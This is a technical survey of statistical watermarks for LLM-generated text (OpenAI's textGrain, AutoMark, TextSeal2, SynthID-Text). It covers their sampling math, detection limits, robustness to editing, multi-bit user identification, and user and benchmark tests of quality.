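OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, set out the company's plans for marking text under the AI Act. The mark, called textGrain, will go into eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). OpenAI built the watermark around an entropy budget, β, a setting between 0 and 1 that gives the share of each token's entropy the key may remove.

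Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give the mechanism in formulas. For each token, the sampler works as follows:

1. The key and the preceding few tokens sort the vocabulary into B blocks. A block's probability is the sum of its tokens' probabilities.
2. The key and the same tokens generate a table of random numbers with a row for each block and m columns. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A high number counts as a low cost.
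3. The sampler fills a second table of the same size with probabilities. Each row must add up to the probability of its block, and each column to 1/m. Within those limits, the sampler puts as much probability as the budget allows where the keyed numbers are high.
4. The key picks one column.
5. With fresh random numbers, the sampler draws a block according to the probabilities in that column, and then a token from that block according to the model's own probabilities.

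Step 3 is an optimal-transport problem, a type of problem that mathematicians first studied as the cheapest way to move goods from where they are to where people need them. Here the blocks supply probability and the columns receive it. If G(b, j) is the keyed number in row b and column j, and π(b, j) is the probability that the sampler puts there, the problem is to

maximise Σ π(b, j) G(b, j), subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ βH

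where H is the entropy of the next token and π₀ is the table in which every column has the same mix of blocks. In that table, the choice of column has no influence on the word. The KL limit therefore caps how much the key can reveal about the token.

For the 50/50 choice, H is 1 bit, so a β of 0.12 gives a budget of 0.12 bits. Put "grey" and "overcast" in separate blocks and use two columns. With made-up keyed numbers, the solution is:

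| Block | Column 1: keyed number | Column 1: probability | Column 2: keyed number | Column 2: probability | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 1.2 | 0.35 | −0.4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| overcast | −0.7 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If the key picks column 1, the odds are 35 to 15, or 70/30 in favour of "grey". If it picks column 2, they are 30/70. The key is equally likely to pick either column, and each row adds up to 0.5, so the average over the two columns stays at 50/50. The KL divergence from a table with 0.25 in every cell is 0.12 bits, which uses the whole budget. With a β of 0.5, the tilt would be 89/11. With a β of 1, the column would determine the word, and with a β of 0 there would be no mark.

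The budget shrinks as the model becomes more certain. A choice between 90% and 10% has 0.47 bits of entropy, so the same β of 0.12 lets the key remove less than 0.06 bits. To check a text, the detector repeats steps 1, 2 and 4 for each token and looks up the keyed number for the token's block and column. It converts each number into a score that averages 1 in unmarked text, then adds up the scores.

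A scheme can also use up entropy without producing much evidence of the mark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied long texts in which the model is nearly certain of most words, and asked how small the chance of the model choosing any word other than the most likely one can get before detection fails. For an unedited text of n tokens, that chance must stay well above 1/√n for textGrain with a fixed number of columns, but only well above 1/n for Aaronson's scheme. At 10,000 tokens, these thresholds are roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

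The researchers attribute textGrain's weakness to its finite number of columns. To show that the entropy budget isn't the cause, they built a randomised version of Aaronson's scheme that removes the same amount of entropy but remains detectable where textGrain does not. Adding columns to textGrain helps up to a point, but the computation per token grows with the size of the table.

### Blending the key with fresh noise

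AutoMark, a scheme by Thibaud Gloaguen, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev, limits the key's influence without solving an optimisation problem at every token. Sander and colleagues describe how it blends Aaronson's keyed numbers with noise. Each candidate's keyed number R, between 0 and 1, becomes

R̃ = Φ(ρ Φ⁻¹(R) + √(1 − ρ²) η)

Φ⁻¹ converts R into a position on the standard bell curve, η is a fresh random draw from the same curve, and Φ converts the mixture back into a number between 0 and 1. This is a Gaussian copula, which correlates two random numbers without changing the distribution of either. Because the squares of the two weights add to 1, R̃ is uniform for every value of ρ, and the race between tokens still picks each one with its own probability. At ρ = 1 this is Aaronson's scheme, and at ρ = 0 the key has no effect.

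In the earlier race, "overcast" had a keyed number of 0.8 and finished at 0.74, beating "grey" at 1.16. If ρ is 0.9 and the noise for "grey" is zero, the winner depends on the noise for "overcast". Noise of −1 lowers its number to 0.63 and raises its finishing time to 1.56, so "grey" wins. With noise of +1, "overcast" still wins. The same key and preceding words can therefore now produce different text.

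ρ has much the same role as textGrain's β. Sander and colleagues calculate that values of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove roughly 30%, 50% and 70% of a token's entropy when there are many candidates. The copula also wastes little of what it removes. For weak marks, on 5,169 next-token distributions from the model Qwen3.5-9B, it reached on average 97% of the best possible ratio of signal to noise. The exchange rate worsens as the mark gets stronger. With eight equally likely tokens, the detector recovers 85% of the removed entropy as evidence at ρ = 0.5 but only 71% at 0.95.

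*TextSeal* used a cruder method of restoring variety, picking one of two keys at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key was picked, so it has to average the scores from both. This halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. *TextSeal2* merges the two keys' numbers into one and then applies AutoMark's copula, so every token depends on the merged number that the detector uses.

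### What repetition gives away

Removing entropy makes answers more alike, though it doesn't make any single answer worse. With the 50/50 choice, two unmarked answers agree half the time. Two answers marked with a key that tilts the odds to 70/30 agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Over ten such choices, the chance that the two answers match every time rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 230. If the key fully determines each token, the answers always match.

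Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, cites a warning from the supplement to Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text paper that similarity between responses could lower the quality of a system that generates many responses and keeps the best. The effect could be large if the key fully determined the response. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, but if all ten were copies of one attempt, the chance would still be 20%.

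Keyvan raises a related problem for people who repeat a question to see whether the answers agree. Suppose a model gives the right year of a battle 60% of the time and the same wrong year otherwise. The majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. Under Aaronson's scheme, if the same few words come just before the year in each answer, all five answers give the same year, which is right only 60% of the time. The person asking might trust that year more because the answers agree.

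There is little direct evidence of how much variety deployed watermarks remove. Keyvan cites a test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times to describe a trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened in nearly the same way, while three of the unmarked model's answers opened differently. The test can illustrate the effect, but five answers to one prompt are too few to measure its size.

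Sander and colleagues provide a better measurement, though for mathematics rather than creative writing. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer 100 competition problems 16 times each and compared the answers to each problem using Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences they share. The score was 44.8 without a watermark and between 45.6 and 46.8 under six watermark configurations, several of which let the key remove half or more of a typical token's entropy. A likely reason for the small change is that the answers soon diverge, and once their recent words differ, the key gives them unrelated numbers.

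Repeated phrases have the same effect whether they recur within one text, as the poem's refrain does, or across different users' texts. Sander and colleagues counted how often three-token windows recurred within an answer. They found repeats at 2.3% of positions in prose answers of 1,024 tokens, 11% in code, 16% in reasoning traces for general questions, and 34% in reasoning traces for programming problems.

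At these positions, AutoMark continues the earlier race, which recovers part of the signal lost to masking. On the reasoning traces for programming problems, this raised detection after 512 tokens from 53% to 61%, with no measurable distortion.

### Speed or signal

*Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes adding a version of Aaronson's scheme to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The two challenges it lists are maintaining diversity and handling speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check.

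Suppose the two models give these probabilities for the next word:

| | grey | overcast | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Large model | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Without a watermark, the small model draws a word. The large model always accepts a word to which it gives at least as much probability as the small model does, so "overcast" and "dull" always pass. It gives "grey" a third of the probability that the small model does, so "grey" passes a third of the time. Overall, 60% of drafts pass. When a draft fails, the large model draws a replacement from the words to which the small model gave too little probability, choosing "overcast" a quarter of the time and "dull" three quarters. Each word then appears in the final text with exactly the probability that the large model gives it.

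A provider can mark this text by using the key to choose the small model's drafts and checking them against the ordinary probabilities. The acceptance rate stays at 60%, but the key's numbers have already selected "grey", which shifts the odds among the remaining numbers. If the sampler reuses them to choose a replacement, it picks "dull" 86% of the time instead of 75%, so the text is no longer distortion-free. Other schemes therefore draw replacements from fresh noise or a second key, which weakens the mark. In Sander and colleagues' main test, the tokens that the large model adds at the end of each round made up 37% of the text.

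Alternatively, the provider can apply the key to both models' probabilities before comparing them. The mark keeps its full strength, but the models agree less often. In this example, if both models run Aaronson's race with the same keyed numbers, they pick the same word only 55% of the time. Under some keys the small model gives "overcast" a higher probability than the large one does, and under others a lower one. These differences partly cancel when averaged over all keys, but each causes rejections under its own key.

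Zhengmian Hu and Heng Huang called this trade-off between speed and signal inevitable in 2024, and proposed methods that keep one or the other. Sander and colleagues adapted part of their proof to obtain a general limit. If p and q are the large and small models' distributions, and p̃ and q̃ are the distributions of the final and drafted tokens under one key,

acceptance rate ≤ 1 − average TV(p̃, q̃) ≤ 1 − TV(p, q)

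where TV is total variation distance and the average is over keys. The right-hand side is the rate without a watermark, or 60% in the example.

*TextSeal2* nearly avoids the trade-off. It resumes the race from where the losing tokens stood, as AutoMark does at repeated windows, and this second race decides which drafts to keep and which token to write next. The key therefore influences the replacements too, without biasing them, and the large model accepts as many drafts as it would without a watermark. The replacements carry a slightly weaker mark, with an average detection score of 1.34 against 1.42 for the drafts. Speculative decoding lowers *TextSeal2*'s detection rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. Hu and Huang's result rules out keeping both full speed and full strength, but it allows schemes that lose very little of either.

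### Five schemes at equal variety

Designers can always make a scheme look easier to detect by letting it remove more variety from the text. Sander and colleagues therefore compared five schemes at equal Self-BLEU, adjusting each one's strength to match the variety of *TextSeal*'s output. Qwen3.5-9B wrote answers of up to 200 tokens to questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each configuration, they measured detection on 3,000 answers, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They measured variety on 32 answers to each of 100 questions, or 16 with speculative decoding, in which a much smaller Qwen model drafted eight tokens per round.

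| Scheme | Answers detected, ordinary decoding | Answers detected, speculative decoding | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | unchanged |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | unchanged |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% | unchanged |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 89% | 67% | unchanged |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own method | – | 84% | 5% fewer |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | unchanged |

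With ordinary decoding, four of the five methods are within the margin of error of one another, and *TextSeal* trails because of the coin toss. The methods differ more with speculative decoding. AutoMark and *TextSeal2* produce statistically identical text without drafting, so the gap between 60% and 89% comes entirely from how they choose the last token of each round. OpenAI's method, which compares the marked distributions, keeps most of the signal, but the large model accepts fewer drafts, so output falls from 2.74 to about 2.6 tokens per round.

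textGrain also adds a delay. Its transport problem depends on the model's probabilities for the current token, and the model can't start on the next token until the sampler has solved it. The usual method, known as Sinkhorn iteration, rescales the rows and columns of the table in turn until both add up correctly. In Meta's implementation this took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token, or 2% to 6% of a 50-millisecond step, and a stripped-down version took 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds. Most of *TextSeal2*'s extra work doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it can run while the model is computing them. Arranged this way, it added less than 1% to each step.

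Meta's researchers designed *TextSeal2* and ran the comparison themselves. They rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report because OpenAI had released no code, so OpenAI's real settings may perform better. With ordinary decoding and 100-token answers, *TextSeal2* led textGrain by 11 percentage points on a Llama model but trailed it by 5 on a larger Qwen model. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID, but Rijo found no figures for those comparisons in OpenAI's documents.

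Software can also introduce distortion that the theory rules out. The original *TextSeal* rounded its keyed numbers to one of 8,191 values, so rare tokens were chosen slightly too rarely. At positions where the model had more than 100 candidate tokens, the average log-loss of the chosen token was 0.042 nats too low. These positions made up less than 1% of the total, and *TextSeal2* corrects the error by using higher-precision numbers.

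The newest scheme, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026), also tries to recover what earlier ones gave up. It combines several hidden sets of keys with an optional Gaussian copula and a stronger detector, and it supports speculative decoding. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, with variety and serving efficiency close to those of an unmarked model. A better detector can get more evidence from each bit of entropy, so the provider can remove less of it, but the limit on evidence per token still applies.

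### Gruber's objection

Some users object to even a very small loss of quality. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), John Gruber calls it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" is a different sentence from "He jumped at the opportunity". He accepts that a model must balance quality against speed and price, because all three matter to him as a user. But provenance does nothing for him, and the mark would appear even in conversations that nobody else will read.

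He also argues that a watermark must make text worse by definition, because it sometimes makes the model's best word less likely and a worse one more likely. This does happen under a given key. But averaged over keys, a distortion-free scheme leaves the best word's probability unchanged, so the text is no worse on average.

Gruber's demand for the best word at every point also conflicts with how models write well. In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, Gruber (2026) grants that always choosing the most likely word gives poor results and that some randomness improves the prose. Even without a watermark, a model will sometimes write "bananas" when it gave "pineapple" a higher probability.

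The remaining question is whether the key's randomness is as good as ordinary randomness. In *Text Watermarking* (2026), the software developer Tim Bray sums up the technique as "Remember the seed", where the seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random numbers. Daniel Jalkut, another developer, made a similar point when he replied to Gruber that reversing the digits of a random number leaves it just as random. Keyvan answers that if providers had only swapped one set of random numbers for another, repeated answers would not become more alike.

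Bray and Jalkut are right when the model is asked for a single answer, but Keyvan's view holds once a writer asks for several. This difference matters for the kind of work Gruber cares about. In Keyvan's example, a writer dislikes the ending of a sentence, asks the model for another, dislikes that too and presses retry. A watermark makes the writer more likely to get the rejected ending again.

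## How much evidence a passage can carry

The less a watermark degrades a text, the longer the text has to be before a detector can find the mark. Critics could therefore object that even a harmless mark is too faint to be useful. A provider also needs far more evidence to identify the user behind a text than to identify which company's model wrote it.

### The basic count

Mistral explains detection with coin tosses. Suppose someone generates a long list of tosses from a secret number and later finds a run of 12 tosses that matches the list. A fair coin would match by chance once in 2^12, or 4,096, attempts. Each matching toss halves the probability of a coincidence, so it supplies ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence. Ten matching tosses are enough for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

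Tokens work in the same way but usually supply less evidence each. An ideal detector adds up their evidence as in the 70/30 example, but here in nats instead of bits. Let I be the average per token in marked text, so that n tokens supply nI on average. The detector reports a mark when the total reaches ln(1/α). Every text that passes is then at least 1/α times as likely with the mark as without it. With the mark, the probabilities of all these texts add up to at most 1, so without it they add up to at most α. The false-positive rate is therefore no higher than α, and a typical marked text passes once

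n ≥ ln(1/α) / I

A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 6.9 nats of evidence. At 0.2 nats per token, about what Aaronson's scheme yields when two words are equally likely, that takes 35 tokens, or a long sentence. At 0.02 nats per token, as in exact code or arithmetic, it takes 345. Sander and colleagues proved that a token can't supply more evidence than the entropy the key removes from it. When the model gives one token a 99.7% probability, there are only 0.02 nats of entropy to remove.

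These figures are lower bounds for any detector, because processing data never increases KL divergence. To catch 95% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector needs at least 6.4 nats on average. Practical detectors need a good deal more. If every token is a choice between two equally likely words, the bound for Aaronson's scheme is 36 tokens, but his detector needs 50 tokens to catch half of the marked texts and about 110 to catch 95%. Some texts supply less evidence than average, and adding up simple scores wastes some of that evidence. Detectors also skip some tokens. For example, textGrain's detector counts only the first occurrence of each window of preceding tokens.

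### The limit for a whole text

*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the lowest miss rate that any watermark and detector can achieve together. The result assumes that the false-positive rate must stay below α for every possible human author, including one who always writes the same thing.

The reason for the limit is easiest to see for one particular text, x. A person might write exactly x, so the detector may flag x under at most a share α of the keys. Suppose the marked model writes x with probability P(x). At most α of that probability can fall on keys that flag it, and the detector misses the rest. Adding up over all texts gives

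lowest miss rate = Σ (P(x) − α)₊

where the plus sign means that negative terms count as zero.

If α is 1 in 1,000, the detector misses at least 99.9% of answers from a model that always answers "4", and at least 90% from a model that chooses among 100 equally likely answers. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the lowest possible miss rate is zero. That choice has 6.9 nats of entropy, the same number as in the basic count.

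The limit depends only on the model's probabilities, α and the permitted distortion. Designers can't improve on it by choosing the keyed random numbers differently, although a good choice lets the detector work without access to the model.

### What OpenAI's detection rates imply

Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, found textGrain's mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The basic count requires 4.6 nats of evidence at that rate.

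These results can be used to estimate roughly how much evidence each token carries. The estimate assumes that the detector's total score follows a bell curve with the same spread in marked and unmarked text. The 1% threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average. For 80% of marked passages to pass it, their average must be 3.17 standard deviations above the unmarked average. A shift of z standard deviations is equivalent to z²/2 nats of evidence, so the 200-token result implies 5.0 nats in total, or 0.025 per token. The 400-token result implies 0.020 per token.

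In psychology, where a writer has plenty of freedom, textGrain's detector gets about as much evidence from each token as the basic count allowed for exact code. The entropy budget limits how much the key can use, and the detector recovers only part of that. If this estimate is right, reaching a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would require at least 280 to 350 tokens of ordinary prose.

Doubling the length raised detection from 80% to 95%. If all passages carried the mark equally strongly, detection would have risen to 98%. The difference suggests that a minority of passages contain much less evidence than the rest.

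Mistral's Keyrings seems to do better. Its detection rates were 91% to 95% for 256-token outputs at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which is about 0.04 nats per token by the same arithmetic. The comparison is only a loose one because Mistral used different models and text.

### Why mathematics does worse

OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics and other content with less flexibility in word choice. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) identify coding as another hard case. Many tokens in such text are almost certain in advance. In the mathematics reasoning that Wang and colleagues examined, about half of the positions had so little entropy that a key using all of it would get less than 5 nats from 500 such tokens.

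Near-certain tokens also make detection harder if the detector simply adds up every token's score. Their scores vary as much as the others', so they add noise but no signal. If half the tokens in a 200-token passage become certain and the rest stay as they were in psychology, the signal halves and the noise stays the same. The average marked score then drops from 3.17 to 1.58 standard deviations above the unmarked average, and detection falls from 80% to about 23%. A detector that could leave out the certain tokens would still catch about 46%.

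In *TTMARK*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly approximate the average signal per token in low-entropy text as proportional to entropy. The total signal grows in proportion to the text's length, while the noise grows only with the square root of the length, so a text with half the entropy per token has to be four times as long to be equally detectable.

Their remedy is to mark pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones. A pair has about twice the entropy of one token, and there are half as many pairs to add noise. Under the approximation, this strengthens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of √2, which is as good as doubling the length of the text. With 200-token continuations of web text from a small Llama model, it raised detection of SynthID-Text's mark as follows:

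| False-positive rate | SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text on token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 71.8% | 87.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60.5% | 79.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Pairing leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. It adds no entropy, but it lets a simple detector use more of the entropy already there. It also requires more computation, because the model has to work out what would follow every plausible first token before it can choose a pair. If the tokens are almost certain, there is no unused entropy for pairing to recover.

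### What editing removes

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, gives OpenAI's results for edited text. The detector found the mark in 92% of 400-token texts before editing, 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after 25% were replaced.

That is more damage than the replaced words alone would cause. If the signal fell only in proportion to the words replaced, the bell-curve estimate would put detection at about 85% after replacing a tenth of the words and about 68% after replacing a quarter. Working backwards from the published rates suggests that about 73% of the signal survived the lighter edit and 37% survived the heavier one.

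There are two likely reasons. First, the detector uses the preceding tokens to look up each token's keyed number, so replacing one word also spoils the scores of the next few tokens. If each score depended on a token and its two predecessors, 73% of scores would survive the lighter edit and 42% the heavier one, which is close to the estimates. Second, synonyms exist mainly where the writer had a choice of words, and those words held the most evidence.

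A longer text can make up for editing, but the required length grows with the inverse square of the surviving signal. If 37% of the signal survives, a text would need about 3,000 tokens to be as detectable as 400 unedited ones. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's textGrain paper, told the newspaper that the mark mainly helps against people who copy and paste AI text without changing it, but does little against careful rewriting.

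Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how heavy the editing can be before no detector succeeds. Their text has n tokens, of which a share n^(−p) still carries the mark. The model's chance of writing anything other than its favourite token is n^(−q). A larger p therefore means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. As n grows, detection is possible under these conditions:

- textGrain with a fixed number of columns: p + q < 1/2
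- Aaronson's scheme, also called Gumbel-max: 2p + q < 1

Whether a watermark can be detected depends on the number of tokens in the passage (n), the share of them that still carry the mark (s), and the chance that the model picks a token other than its most likely one (p). For textGrain, s × p must stay well above 1/√n. For Aaronson's scheme, s² × p must stay well above 1/n. Ignoring constant factors, if a passage has 10,000 tokens and p is one in ten, textGrain's mark becomes undetectable once about 10% of the tokens still carry it, while Aaronson's lasts until about 3% do. If p is one in a hundred, textGrain's mark is at the limit of detection before anyone edits the text, while Aaronson's lasts until about 10% of the tokens still carry it.

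The two conditions are the same when q is zero, as in prose where the model is often unsure of the next word. textGrain is therefore at a disadvantage only in predictable text, such as code and formulas. The large losses from editing in OpenAI's tests don't depend on this disadvantage.

Aaronson's scheme also needs a better detector than the usual sum of token scores to reach its limit. In predictable text, the evidence comes from a few tokens with extremely high scores, which are hard to detect in a sum that includes thousands of ordinary ones. A detector that adds up scores has the same limit for both schemes, p + q = 1/2. With textGrain's fixed number of columns, no other detector can go beyond that limit, though some make the miss rate fall faster as texts get longer. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a detector that looks for an excess of high scores at several thresholds at once.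 Their detector would also benefit from extra columns, which don't improve the sum.

### Naming a user or a session

OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced marks that identify the company's model. OpenAI's detector does not identify the user, and Anthropic describes its watermark as carrying no identifying information. To trace leaks or fraud to an account, a provider would need a multi-bit watermark, which contains a number.

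A 24-bit number can distinguish 16.8 million users. To read it, the detector in effect tests the text against every possible number, and each test can produce a false match. At a false-positive rate of 1% per test, about 168,000 users would wrongly match an ordinary text. In their paper on multi-bit marks, He and colleagues prove that the best possible scheme divides the allowance for false alarms, α, equally among the m possible messages, so α becomes α/m in the formula for the lowest miss rate. The evidence required rises from ln(1/α) to ln(1/α) + ln m. For 24 bits, ln m is 16.6 nats, which requires about 83 more tokens at 0.2 nats each.

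The table gives the minimum lengths. The last row is for a provider that gives each session a unique number, which takes 39 bits for a billion sessions a day over a year.

| What the mark has to establish, at 1 in 1,000 | Evidence needed | Tokens at 0.2 nats | Tokens at 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| which provider's model wrote the text | 6.9 nats | 35 | 345 |
| which of 16.8 million users | 23.5 nats | 118 | 1,177 |
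| which of 365 billion sessions | 33.9 nats | 170 | 1,697 |

The required length grows with the logarithm of m, the number of possible answers, so going from users to sessions multiplies m by more than 20,000 but the length by only 1.4. The evidence per token affects the length far more. OpenAI's watermark provides an estimated 0.02 nats or so per token, at which naming a user would take nearly 1,200 unedited tokens, or about 900 words. If someone replaced a tenth of the words, it would take about 2,200 tokens. This is feasible for a long report but not for an email or a product review.

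Investigators sometimes need less evidence from a single passage. If they have a list of 1,000 suspects and the detector can test each one's number separately, ln m falls from 16.6 nats to 6.9. They can also add up the evidence from several texts if they know one account produced them all, for example because the texts appeared on the same blog. They can't do this with session numbers, which change with every conversation.

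*CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) shows how to put a number into text without changing the model's probabilities on average. The sampler runs Aaronson's race, but the random numbers depend on the message as well as the key and the preceding tokens. To avoid testing all 16.8 million values of a 24-bit number, a provider could split it into three chunks of eight bits. The preceding tokens would determine which chunk each new token carries, and the decoder would try the 256 possible values of each chunk, 768 in all.

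Scores for a wrong value follow the same distribution as scores for unmarked text, which is known exactly. The decoder can therefore calculate an upper bound on the probability that its best candidate is wrong, and return no answer if that bound is too high. Earlier multi-bit schemes returned whichever message scored highest, however weak the evidence, which is a serious flaw if someone might lose a job over the result. Batorski and colleagues also find that each extra bit requires about ln 2 more nats of evidence, in line with the general theory.

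Tolerating less error and splitting the identifier into chunks both increase the amount of text needed. Suppose again that every token is a choice between two equally likely words, and that the provider accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of returning any wrong chunk. The general bound is then 122 tokens, while CertMark's text-only decoder would need about 350 to have an even chance of certifying each of the three chunks.

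A second decoder uses the prompt and the model to recompute the probability of each token, and ignores tokens the model was certain of. This recovers more of the message, but the provider has to know the prompt. When a text turns up on a website without its prompt, the provider can use only the weaker decoder.

### What extra distortion would buy

A provider could instead strengthen the mark by allowing some distortion. *Fundamental Limits*, by He and colleagues, gives the exact trade-off when distortion is measured by total variation distance. Each percentage point of distance between the marked and unmarked distributions, averaged over keys, lowers the best possible miss rate by one percentage point, as long as there are enough unlikely texts to shift probability to. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely answers, the miss rate was 90%. A distance of 10 points lowers it to 80%,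 but a tenth of the answers are then ones the unmarked model would hardly ever give.

Letting each key change the odds more is a better bargain when several words are plausible. Kim and colleagues set a limit on how far any one key may move the probabilities of each token. For a choice between two equally likely words, the limits buy the following:

| Largest change under one key | Odds | Evidence per token | Minimum tokens at 1 in 1,000 |
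|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60/40 | 0.020 nats | 343 |
| 20 points | 70/30 | 0.082 nats | 84 |
| 40 points | 90/10 | 0.368 nats | 19 |

Doubling the change makes the evidence at least four times as strong. If equally many keys favour each word, the provider loses variety but not the quality of single answers. If the limit is on KL divergence instead, a limit of 0.02 nats per token under every key allows at most 0.02 nats of evidence per token for telling marked text from the same model's unmarked text.

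The trade-off gets much worse in passages that can carry the least evidence. Suppose the model gives one token a 99% probability and another 1%. That choice has 0.056 nats of entropy, which is the most evidence a distortion-free watermark can get from it. To reach 0.2 nats, half of the keys would have to raise the unlikely token's probability to about 19% while the other half reduced it to zero. The token would then appear 9.5% of the time on average, nearly ten times as often as without the watermark. Few readers would mind if it were a harmless synonym, but if it were a wrong digit, the provider would have made the model's arithmetic errors nearly ten times as common.

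There are also ways to strengthen the signal without distortion. In Batorski and colleagues' tests, the decoder with access to the model recovered a larger share of the hidden bits than schemes that biased the model's probabilities. For textGrain, a larger entropy budget extends the range of detectable texts only up to a point, after which the number of columns becomes the constraint.

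## Whether readers and benchmarks notice a watermark

In theory, a distortion-free watermark doesn't make single answers worse, averaged over keys. Experiments could still find a loss, because software may not implement the scheme exactly, a provider uses one key rather than an average over all keys, and some schemes distort the text by design. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have each tested their own watermarks and found no meaningful loss. The strength of that evidence depends on how small a loss each test could have detected.

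### Thumbs up and thumbs down

DeepMind ran by far the largest test. For their 2024 paper on SynthID-Text, Dathathri and colleagues served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates with those of the unwatermarked model. They found no statistically significant difference in feedback from nearly 20 million responses. Anthropic cites this result in support of its own version of the watermark.

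A test like this can miss a real difference if it is small compared with the random variation in the ratings. Suppose half of the responses carried the mark, so that each group had n = 10 million, and users gave a thumbs-down to a share p of them. The typical size of a chance difference between the groups is

standard error = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With the usual 5% threshold for significance, a test has an 80% chance of finding a real difference of 2.8 standard errors. For three possible values of p, this gives:

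| Responses with a thumbs-down | Smallest change the test would probably find | As a share of all thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 percentage points | 4% |
| 1% | 0.012 percentage points | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.027 percentage points | 0.5% |

If only a tenth of the responses were watermarked, the middle figure would be 0.021 points. Ratings from the same person also tend to be similar, which would raise all the figures somewhat.

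This test is sensitive to any loss that users notice. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of ordinary answers and 5% of answers that the watermark has spoiled. The test would then probably have found the loss if the watermark spoiled one answer in 320.

A loss confined to one kind of work is harder to detect. If 2% of responses were code and the watermark harmed only those, the thumbs-down rate for code would have to rise from 1% to about 1.6% before the change was detectable in the overall rate. Analysts who looked at code separately could detect a rise of about 0.09 percentage points.

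Some losses would never affect the ratings. A user who asks when a battle took place may well click thumbs up on a wrong year, since people who have to ask usually can't tell it's wrong. Someone who sees a single answer also can't know that a hundred other users got nearly the same one.

### Two answers side by side

DeepMind also asked people to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers directly, and they saw no difference in quality. Meta's researchers used the same method for *TextSeal*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to answer 6,000 questions in 50 to 150 words of plain prose, once with the watermark and once without.

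Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer carried the mark. Meta hired them through the company Appen and required postgraduate education and native-level fluency. They could prefer either answer, or call the two equally good or equally bad. The majority view came out as follows:

| Language | Pairs | Marked answer preferred | Unmarked answer preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
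| English | 2,000 | 124 | 146 | 1,730 |
| Arabic | 1,000 | 201 | 181 | 618 |
| Chinese | 1,000 | 84 | 74 | 842 |
| Hindi | 1,000 | 91 | 89 | 820 |
| Japanese | 1,000 | 143 | 130 | 727 |
| All | 6,000 | 643 | 620 | 4,737 |

The watermarked answers won by 23 pairs, or 0.4% of the total. The study would probably have detected a true lead of 1.7%, or about 100 pairs, for either side.

A small study can miss a real difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence of equality. Meta's researchers therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a stated margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the results passed the test overall and in every language except Arabic, which narrowly failed. That margin is generous, but the overall result would have met a much stricter one, because the 90% confidence interval runs from a 0.6-point lead for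 the unmarked answers to a 1.4-point lead for the marked ones.

Readers preferred the unmarked answers only in English, by 1.1% of pairs. Chance could easily explain this, but the English results are also compatible with a true preference of up to about 2.5%.

Besides pairs that readers found equally good, the "no preference" column includes 1,157 pairs where the majority thought both answers were bad and 706 where the three annotators didn't reach a majority. In Arabic, readers found both answers bad more often (287 pairs) than both good (168). A small loss of quality could be hard to notice in answers that are already poor, so the result might have been different with a better model.

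### Benchmarks and the luck of the key

Benchmarks can reveal errors that readers overlook, because a program checks every answer against a known solution. Meta's researchers ran 12 benchmarks on the model Qwen3.5-27B, covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and common sense. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the watermark stronger, the average was 69.1% with it and 69.3% without it.

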